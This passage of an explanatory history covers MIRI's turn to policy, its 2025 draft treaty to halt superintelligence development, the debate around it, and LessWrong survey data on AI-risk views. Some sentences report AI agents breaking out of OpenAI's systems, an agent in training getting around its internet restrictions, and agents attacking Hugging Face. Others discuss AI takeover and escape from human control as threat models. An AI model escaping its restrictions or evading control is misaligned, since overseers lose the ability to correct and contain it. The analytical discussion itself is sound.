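He expected policy and communications to take priority over research, reversing the order MIRI had kept since 2013. He called these efforts very unlikely to save humanity, but said every other plan looked worse.

MIRI gave two reasons for the change: it had less hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and more hope that the public and governments would listen. The timing suggests that the second reason was decisive. Yudkowsky was already close to despair about alignment in June 2022, when he published *AGI Ruin*, so his view of it could hardly get much worse. Yet in August he still defended his advice not to turn the public against the companies. By the following March he was asking for a worldwide ban in a mass-market magazine. His opinion of the public had much more room to improve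 in those months, and he wrote in the article that many people outside the field had reacted sensibly when they first heard about the danger.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also contributed to this shift. They impressed some of MIRI's staff more than expected, and made it seem more plausible that companies could reach dangerous AI with few new ideas. In a poll that autumn, MIRI's researchers gave a median estimate of nine years until general AI. One of Alexander's readers had argued in 2022 that short timelines favour staying close to today's companies, because those companies will be the ones to build it. MIRI concluded the opposite because it expected the companies to fail at alignment however much influence safety people had inside them.

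MIRI's leaders wanted the halt to be temporary. Soares and Yudkowsky thought humans at their present level of intelligence shouldn't attempt alignment at all. They wanted people to use the time to make humans smarter, perhaps by running copies of human minds on computers, and leave alignment to those smarter humans. Wei Dai had proposed something similar to MIRI years before. Some readers thought such copies were many decades away. Another reader worried that a copy of even the kindest person, sped up and left running for millions of subjective years, might accidentally destroy everyone else.

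One person inside MIRI also disagreed, arguing in the announcement itself that research was still MIRI's greater advantage. This person thought MIRI would achieve more over the next few years by persuading scientific advisers and company leaders than by hoping for substantial regulation. A forum reader thought MIRI would probably gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical work. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers*, a later critique, called the political strategy of people trying to slow AI "hopelessly confused".

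In May 2024 MIRI published a communications plan that stated its aim more bluntly: to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development everywhere. MIRI would not make the request sound more moderate, because it thought governments would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they really understood that superintelligence would kill everyone.

MIRI asked governments that weren't ready to stop AI development to at least prepare an "off switch", meaning the laws and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. People who disagree about whether to stop AI can still agree that governments should have this ability. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the American government to help build the tools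 to slow AI development if that became necessary. They had not yet asked for a slowdown, but many worked for the companies that Yudkowsky had been afraid to alienate four years earlier.

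## 2024 to 2026: the proposed treaty and the disagreement over it

By the autumn of 2025, MIRI had been asking governments for two years to halt the development of more capable general AI. In November, its Technical Governance Team published a full draft treaty for such a halt in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper proposed a coalition led by the United States and China that other countries would join over time.

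The draft defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows how much more training would produce one, so members would also have to stop work that brings it materially closer. Most of the draft's fifteen articles are about keeping this second promise, the halt.

### Computing power and chips

The draft treaty prohibits any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show its code and data to the coalition's staff and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Anyone could do a smaller run without reporting it.

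Hardware limits use the H100, an Nvidia chip that does up to 989 trillion operations a second. Nobody could keep more than 16 of them, or the equivalent in other chips, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At full speed they do about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, and would reach the 10²² threshold after

10²² / (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

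or about a week. The same calculation gives the times below, though real training never runs at full speed and would take longer.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 16 H100s | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10²¹ | 18 hours | No permission needed |
| Medium-sized model | 10²³ | 10 weeks | Needs approval |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 years | Prohibited |
| GPT-4 | over 10²⁵ | over 20 years | Prohibited |

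The ceiling is well below what companies were already doing, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because better algorithms would make models of a given size more capable by the time governments signed. They point out that the 1922 naval treaty also set limits below the existing level and required its signatories to scrap warships.

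Each country would have 120 days to move its larger groups of chips into declared facilities and give the coalition a register of them, with locations and serial numbers. The country would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are, with inspectors inside.

The MIRI team thinks a data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is very hard to hide, and that intelligence agencies can probably find one with about 10,000. Smaller ones are harder to find, and a hidden group of 1,000 H100s could in principle reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about twelve days. Nobody would spot it from a satellite, so the coalition would have to rely on sales records, informants and police work inside a country whose government might be cheating. The team expects models trained at that limit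 to be safe with 2025 algorithms, which leaves some margin for error.

### Why the draft also limits research

That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. The team uses an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. If this continued, then after a little over five years somebody could match DeepSeek-V3 with 10²² operations, in a week, on chips that nobody monitors. According to a December 2025 post on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog*, the computation needed to catch up with existing models might fall 60-fold a year, in which case reaching that point would take about 17 months.

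The draft treaty restricts research into training methods that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to build. The restriction also covers research into more efficient AI chips and ways of spreading a training run over many sites. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative, because algorithms could keep improving if the treaty limited only computing power.

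The treaty's proponents think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research it would ban, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs use only approved techniques, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest that someone had done banned research.

The proposed treaty depends on AI continuing to need a lot of computing power. The team admits that it would fail if a different kind of AI that needs far less succeeded. Steven Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from that kind of AI. If he is right, counting chips will achieve little, and governments will have to rely on the research restrictions, which are the hardest part to verify.

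### Enforcement, and how a halt would end

An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the coalition by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body would run inspections and could change the thresholds in an emergency, but those changes would expire after thirty days unless the council approved them.

The coalition would respond to violations with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force against a facility that was developing superintelligence. They would have to explain the attack publicly, limit the harm to others and end it once the work stopped. The treaty adds legal limits to much the same threat that caused an uproar when Yudkowsky made it in *Time* in 2023.

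The draft takes much of its structure from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons. A similar record would be a disaster if, as MIRI thinks, a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone. Members would therefore also have to help stop countries outside the agreement from building one, or at least not obstruct those efforts.

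Under a halt, people could keep running existing models, including those that anyone can download, but nobody could use more than 10²³ operations to train one further. The coalition could make exceptions, even to the main limit, for uses it considered safe, such as medicine and self-driving cars.

The agreement has no end date. Its drafters suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years and agreed on methods that work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Meeting these conditions, they think, could take decades. A five-year pause might reduce the danger substantially, they write, but it might not be enough.

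A country could withdraw with twelve months' notice, during which the others could make sure it kept no means of building superintelligence. The team also foresees a less orderly ending, in which leaders suspect a secret project and have to decide whether to abandon the agreement and try to build superintelligence first.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

A month before the draft appeared, the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement, which tens of thousands of people signed. The statement, reproduced in the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025), calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until both scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

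MIRI's draft also requires expert agreement on safety, but its suggested conditions don't include public consent. If researchers solved alignment to everyone's satisfaction and most people still didn't want a superintelligence, the ban would remain in place under the Statement, but MIRI's main reason for a halt would no longer apply.

The Statement and MIRI's draft also differ on where to stop. The Statement prohibits superintelligence but does not specify how close to it a company may go. Somebody could sign it and still support training much larger models for years, if they expected those models to fall short of superintelligence. MIRI's draft would end such training immediately. A short statement that leaves this open can attract far more signatures than a treaty, but for the same reason those signatures are weak evidence of support for MIRI's plan.

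### MIRI's position in 2026

MIRI repeated its case through 2026 without softening it. In May it published a *Summary* of the treaty for general readers. The *Summary* proposed reaching the full agreement in stages. The United States and China would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and would start tracking chips within their own borders. They would then open direct lines between officials and warn each other of major training runs. Binding limits would come after both sides had tested ways to verify them.

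The governance team had also compared four ways the world might respond to advancing AI. The institute reported in its June newsletter, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (MIRI, 2026), that the team considered a halt the only one without unacceptable risk.

That autumn Aaron Scher, the treaty's first author, wrote a policy statement that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed on MIRI's behalf. He observed that policymakers had only recently learned of a danger MIRI had warned about for two decades. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* in September, on the first anniversary of their book. It reviewed a year in which one of Anthropic's models had shown hacking ability on the level of a national government and AI agents had broken out of OpenAI's systems.

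Soares, now MIRI's president, gave an interview in October to Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*. Mint reported that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 50 percent and said he hadn't paid into his retirement account for a decade. MIRI's research leaders had given a figure of more than 90 percent in 2025, but it had no deadline and assumed that governments wouldn't intervene aggressively, so Soares's lower figure doesn't necessarily mean he had become more hopeful.

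Soares wanted to end the training of general-purpose systems but keep narrower work, such as AI for cancer research. His position matches the draft treaty better than MIRI's description of itself does. MIRI writes on its website that the only reasonable response is to "stop AI development altogether" until someone solves alignment, which readers could easily take as a ban on all AI development, including narrow systems.

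By early December MIRI had warned in another memo that people might soon be unable to shut down a rogue AI. MIRI expected AI agents to become self-sufficient and able to operate outside human control. If so, the "off switch" it had asked governments in 2024 to prepare would work only for a limited time.

### Those who would rather work with the laboratories

Many people who share MIRI's fears work for the companies it wants to stop. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI and now led Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said Anthropic still had no plan for controlling a superintelligence.

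Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger, but Coxon left and Hubinger was still running a research team there. The usual argument for staying is that AI will soon do much of the alignment research, so the people directing that research should be where the best models are. If using AI this way works, a short pause might be enough.

Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now. But they argue that early systems may not be able to solve alignment quickly, and that systems capable enough to do so are more dangerous to build. The plan also requires those systems either to want to help or to do useful work even if they don't, and the team considers both unlikely. They give no new evidence for this, and Christiano's old reply, that people can check research without trusting whoever produced it, still applies.

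Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thinks the companies have no good answer either. *Being Against Handoverism* argues against building superintelligence and letting it take charge for our own good. Some people in the industry also reject that idea, including the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AIs to monitor other AIs. But Barak thinks this will fail on the present path, and Mowshowitz points out that it would require a cap on the speed of progress that Barak doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to a handover he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI.

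Other critics wanted MIRI to keep doing research. A commenter on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* suspected that MIRI was too sure of its own way of thinking about alignment and had concluded too quickly that further work was hopeless. The commenter thought that more people starting from different assumptions might make fast and unexpected progress. A halt would give them time to try, but MIRI's move into policy left fewer people there doing alignment research.

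In his essay on the failed strategy of AI "doomers", Ben Landau-Taylor charged that the movement's own strategy had produced the race. Wei Dai made a similar complaint, but mostly about MIRI's early plan to build the AI itself. If Landau-Taylor is right, people have reason to distrust the movement's next strategy too. But his charge is not a reason to stay close to the laboratories, since the movement helped found and fund them.

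### The cost of stopping, and the power it needs

Matthew Barnett, who had argued that language models should make MIRI more hopeful, also opposes a long halt. In a 2023 forum debate about pausing AI, he argued that a pause could become indefinite and that an indefinite pause would probably do more harm than good. His objection applies to MIRI's draft treaty because the halt would last until researchers met a standard they might never meet.

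Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would mean giving up useful AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and ending the United States' lead. They argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify these losses, since governments strictly regulate nuclear power and other industries over risks hundreds of times less likely. This argument works for anyone who accepts the 10 percent estimate and thinks a halt would remove most of the risk. Barnett is more optimistic about alignment, so he has less reason to accept the losses.

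A halt would also give governments new powers to locate every large group of chips, put inspectors in private data centres and track AI researchers. The drafters admit that a government could abuse these powers, but reply that without a treaty somebody might build an aligned superintelligence, which could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history.

This is an odd argument for MIRI to make, because its leaders think nobody can yet align a superintelligence. If they are right, the handful of people who build one won't control anything. The argument is better suited to readers who are more hopeful about alignment than MIRI is, and who might otherwise prefer an AI race to a treaty enforced by inspections.

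### Whether China and the Senate would agree

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, whose company Gladstone AI wrote an assessment of AI risk for the American government in 2024, also fear losing control of AI but don't expect a treaty. Jeremie Harris called a treaty "a non-starter" in an interview with Liron Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, because the Senate would have to ratify it. He added that the technology to confirm that China had stopped doesn't exist yet.

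The brothers expect the two presidents to strike a deal after a disaster. In one of their examples, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million die. The brothers want the United States to prepare the means of enforcement now, so that an emergency agreement would hold.

MIRI's draft partly addresses the point about technology by starting with inspectors who have constant physical access to the chips and leaving monitoring devices built into the chips for later. Each side would also keep spying on the other. On China's willingness, MIRI published a memo of official statements that it interprets as showing interest in global AI governance since at least 2017. That interest falls well short of agreeing to stop, and the drafters wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to stop.

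MIRI's only answer about the Senate is that political will can appear suddenly, perhaps after a crisis. The Harris brothers expect something similar. They and MIRI differ mainly on whether to campaign for a treaty before the crisis.

### Now or later

Some people would accept a halt later but not now. One forum critic of MIRI believed that if AI became harder to control, people would see a growing number of safety failures well before one that killed everyone. Another participant asked which event, of those that would make such people pause, was the least worrying. This participant also took little comfort from companies' voluntary policies, which companies can change when they become inconvenient.

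Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. They also want to stop before anyone has trained such a model, because until then governments need only control training. Afterwards, governments would also have to control who runs the model and for what, which is much more intrusive. While governments waited, chips would also spread to more places and governments might build secret data centres.

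The events of 2026 make this argument more urgent but also count against the draft, which dates from November 2025 and would let people keep running existing models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models OpenAI had already trained. If those models are now dangerous, then by the team's own reasoning a limit on new training is no longer enough.

Readers of the draft also disagreed about how a halt should end. Some worried that developers would rush through the final steps after a thirty-year pause, and thought a slow, continuous takeoff would be safer. One sympathetic reader replied that anyone with enough control to choose a slow takeoff could choose it after the pause. Others complained that MIRI had no exit plan. The same reader answered that the treaty would at least create an international body able to change the rules.

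Paul Christiano, who has long disagreed with Yudkowsky, moved closer to MIRI on timing. In lectures in late 2026, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he said developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow sharply when it matters most. He compared the chance of an AI takeover to a coin flip if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thought an uncontrolled swarm of AIs might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027.

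Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, warned that shutting AI down is harder than it sounds. He wanted shared safety standards and international coordination to make a slowdown possible. Such a slowdown could become the early stages of MIRI's treaty, or it could give developers time to make their next models safe enough to release.

### When the laboratories called for pacing

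In 2022 many forum members kept quiet about slowing AI because they feared the companies' reaction, but by 2026 the companies were raising the subject themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop the most advanced AI work. In August OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks, and in September it announced a wider pause after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with him.

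In July, employees had called for help with pacing. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, later said about 1,337 people had signed, from companies that also included Google DeepMind and Meta.

This largely removed the worry that asking for caution would turn the industry against safety researchers. It also made it harder to claim that no company would ever stop for safety. But OpenAI chose to pause and could resume whenever it judged its safeguards good enough, so its pauses don't show that companies would hold back for years while a rival caught up. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

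The companies want to pace development so that safety work can keep up with models they still intend to build, while MIRI wants them to halt work on those models until someone has solved alignment. MIRI still welcomed Anthropic's statement in June as an opening, and asked its readers to contact their political representatives about an international halt. The danger for MIRI is that governments may see less need for a treaty if they believe the companies are already slowing down.

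Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute was similarly cautious in September, when world leaders at the United Nations called for limits on the superintelligence race. In *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he welcomed the calls for pacing but said the situation required practical solutions.

A few American politicians went further than the companies. In April, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum on the threat from AI and said there that the Senate had not seriously discussed it. Later in the year, after Meta's chief AI officer warned that superintelligence was arriving, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Her demands were close to what MIRI had been asking for since 2023.

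## What surveys of forum members show

A few dozen prolific writers made most of the arguments about AI takeover. Surveys of LessWrong readers, run since 2009, help show whether ordinary members' views changed along with the leaders'. Members' views hardly changed between 2009 and 2016. But MIRI's leaders became most pessimistic after their main project failed in 2020, and by then far fewer readers were taking the surveys.

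### A vote on the foom debate

Scott Alexander ran the first survey in the spring of 2009, a few months after Hanson and Yudkowsky argued at length about a sudden takeoff. *Survey Results* (2009) covers 166 people, 114 of whom had an opinion about the Singularity. Eighty-five chose Yudkowsky's version and 29 chose Hanson's.

This survey result is the closest thing to a vote on the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and respondents favored Yudkowsky by almost three to one. But they were hardly neutral. On average they had read about half of Overcoming Bias, and slightly more of Yudkowsky's posts than Hanson's. They were also answering on Yudkowsky's new site.

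### Members' expectations, 2009 to 2016

The surveys repeatedly covered three questions: when the Singularity would happen, which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90 percent of humanity before 2100, and how likely humanity was to reach 2100 without such a disaster. The list of disasters included "unfriendly AI", nuclear war, asteroids, pandemics and several others.

The table combines the 2009, 2012 and 2013 figures with those in *2011 Survey Results*, *2014 Survey Results* and *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*. The "recalculated" column gives the share who picked unfriendly AI, counting only people who picked one of the listed disasters.

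| Year | Respondents | Median date of the Singularity | Named unfriendly AI, as published | Recalculated | Chance of reaching 2100: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 166 | 2067 (when it "might" happen) | not reported | – | 80% (73.1%) |
| 2011 | 1,090 | 2080 (even odds of before or after) | 16.5% | 18.3% | 80% (67.6%) |
| 2012 | 1,195 | not reported | 13.5% | 14.7% | 80% (71.1%) |
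| 2013 | 1,636 | 2089 (without absurd answers) | 14.2% | 15.4% | 80% (72.9%) |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 2090 | 16.2% | 17.6% | 80% (72.1%) |
| 2016 | 3,083 | 2080 (assuming it happens) | 17.2% | 17.6% | 80% (76.3%) |

The dates are only roughly comparable because the wording changed. In 2011, respondents had to name the year that the Singularity was equally likely to come before or after, or leave the answer blank if they never expected it. This confused anyone who thought it had less than a 50 percent chance of ever happening. One such respondent assumed that it would happen and answered 2350. By 2016, everyone was instructed to assume that it would happen.

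Some people also suspected in 2011 that respondents gave late dates because an earlier question had made them think of the year 2100. The organiser changed the order of the questions after 104 responses and found no significant difference, though a modest effect could easily go unnoticed in a group that small.

The median date changed much less from survey to survey than dates varied among members. In 2014, a quarter of those who gave a date said 2060 or earlier, and another quarter said 2150 or later.

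The 2016 write-up reports that the share naming unfriendly AI had grown by one percentage point since 2014, but the two figures were calculated differently. The 2014 percentage is out of everybody who took the survey, including more than a hundred people who picked none of the listed disasters. The 2016 percentage is out of the people who answered the question, about half of the 3,083 who took the survey. Among people who picked a listed disaster, the share was 17.6 percent in both years.

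An engineered pandemic came first in all five surveys that reported this question, and unfriendly AI came second or third. One reader thought the 2011 result looked bad for the Singularity Institute, since 38.5 percent of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences but only 16.5 percent named unfriendly AI. But respondents could name only one disaster, so someone who gave an engineered pandemic an 11 percent chance and AI a 10 percent chance would name the pandemic despite being very worried about AI.

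The two questions about disasters do set a rough limit on how worried a typical member was. Someone who gave humanity an 80 percent chance of reaching 2100 had 20 percent left for all the disasters together. If they also thought another disaster was likelier than AI, they could give AI at most half of that, or 10 percent. MIRI's research leaders put extinction from AI at more than 90 percent in 2025, if governments didn't intervene aggressively. (The comparison isn't exact, because the surveys left out anything after 2100 and any takeover that left most people alive.)

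The median estimate of the chance of reaching 2100 was 80 percent in every survey, probably in part because people like round numbers. The mean rose from 67.6 percent in 2011 to 76.3 percent in 2016, too large a change to be chance with so many answers. Either members became more hopeful or more hopeful people took the later survey.

Other answers from 2016 also suggest that takeover wasn't most members' main concern. Respondents had to choose their two biggest worries about machines ending almost all employment. The most common, with 1,066 votes, was that the rich would keep everything. Only 416 chose the worry that the machines would not need humans and would let them starve or get rid of them. In the previous year, 100 respondents had given money to MIRI and 254 to the Against Malaria Foundation.

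### Were committed members more worried?

One forum member used the 2011 survey data to measure respondents' attachment to the community, combining how long they had been around, how much of the Sequences they had read, and their karma (the score from other users' votes). Among 822 respondents, those who were more attached expected the Singularity sooner, thought a catastrophe was more likely, and named unfriendly AI more often.

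The 2014 results seem to contradict this, probably because a variable was mislabeled. Their write-up calls it weird that people who agreed with the Sequences, and with MIRI's mission, tended to believe less in global catastrophic risk. But the variable called "P Global Catastrophic Risk" has a median of 80 percent and a mean of 72.1 percent, almost the same as the chance of *avoiding* a catastrophe in other years. If people were estimating that chance in 2014 too, supporters of MIRI's mission expected more danger than other members did, which is unsurprising.

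The correlation was weak, at −0.17, so support for the mission accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in people's estimates. Members could evidently think MIRI was working on an important problem without expecting to die from it. On average, they rated the mission 3.9 out of 5 and MIRI's effectiveness 3.2.

It is hard to tell from these correlations whether the forum persuaded anybody. Reading hundreds of Yudkowsky's essays may make people worry about AI, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to finish them. The 2013 organiser found that time in the community, taken alone, didn't correlate with anything particularly interesting, and suggested that spending time there failed to change people's views. That analysis used a stricter test of significance than the 2011 one and left out how much people had read, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

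### The people who work on AI risk

In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed a much smaller and more specialised group, about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk (Bensinger 2021, *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*). He asked how much existential risk came from humanity not doing enough technical safety research, and how much came from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Forty-four people, or about 38 percent, replied.

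The median answers were 20 percent for too little research and 30 percent for AI that doesn't do what its deployers intend, according to *Polls and surveys*, a page by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt. It makes sense for the second figure to be higher because, for example, a company in a hurry might not use safety methods that researchers had found. Respondents disagreed widely, with answers ranging from about 1 percent to about 99 percent.

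MIRI's staff gave much higher estimates than the other respondents. A commenter on the EA Forum's copy, *Existential risk from AI survey results*, had predicted this before seeing the answers, but had expected lower numbers overall. The results were about the fourth highest of some fifteen estimates published by then, which is surprising for the combined view of 44 people.

Bensinger warned that people's views might have affected whether they replied. This could matter a lot, because 73 of the people he asked did not reply. About half of the 44 who replied put the risk from too little research at 20 percent or more. Depending on the views of the other 73, the share of everyone he asked who would put the risk that high could be anywhere from about a fifth to about four-fifths.

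Even so, these specialists were probably more worried than AI researchers in general. In a 2022 survey that PauseAI also lists, the researchers' median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5 percent. People who think the danger is tiny mostly don't choose careers in AI risk, so the specialists' higher estimates may reflect what they believed before they took the job, what they learned on it, or both.

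The 2021 survey is good evidence that MIRI was an outlier among people who took the danger seriously even before Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*. But it shows little about ordinary forum members, most of whom did not work in AI. In a 2014 survey of members, only 2.8 percent gave AI as their profession.

### When the members change

About 300 people took the LessWrong survey in 2017 (*This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott’s original survey*), a tenth of the previous year's number. Turnout fell to 61 in 2020, then rose to 186 in 2022 and 558 in 2023 (Screwtape, 2024, *2023 Survey Results*).

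The 61 respondents chose to take part, so they weren't a random sample of the forum. Even in a random sample of that size, a share of 17 percent would have a margin of error of about nine points either way. A survey with so few respondents could miss a large change in members' views or show one that never happened.

The respondents also changed from one survey to the next. The organiser estimated that about 500 of the 1,195 people who took the 2012 survey had also taken the 2011 survey. Among respondents who picked a listed disaster, the share naming unfriendly AI fell from 18.3 percent in 2011 to 14.7 percent in 2012. Even if the 500 returning members were as likely to name it as before, a rate of about 12 percent among the other 700 would have produced this fall. Newcomers could therefore account for all of it, without anyone having changed their mind.

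Conversely, a median can stay steady even as opinions change, if long-standing members become more pessimistic while more hopeful people join. This could have happened in 2016, when the survey's organisers deliberately tried to reach the "diaspora", the people who had drifted from LessWrong to other sites. In one breakdown of the respondents, 837 participated in Slate Star Codex and only 354 in LessWrong itself. Many more people named nuclear war than in 2014, but the organisers couldn't say whether world events or the new respondents were responsible.

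People who leave the forum may also differ from those who stay. Members who grow tired of hearing about AI have a good reason to stop visiting a site where people discuss it constantly, and they will then be missing from the next survey. Their absence would make the remaining members look more worried on average, and long-standing members look more worried than newcomers, even if nobody's opinion ever changed.

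Where a survey is advertised also affects its results. Screwtape, who ran the 2023 survey, had it advertised in one place after another, so responses came in waves, and watched how many arrived in the day or two after each advertisement. An organiser who advertises on a forum for AI researchers one year and on a general blog the next could find a large apparent shift in opinion caused entirely by the change in advertising.

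Following the same people over time would be much more informative. About half of the 2014 respondents had taken an earlier survey. Matching their new answers to their old ones would show how many had become more or less worried, and by how much, regardless of who else had joined or left.
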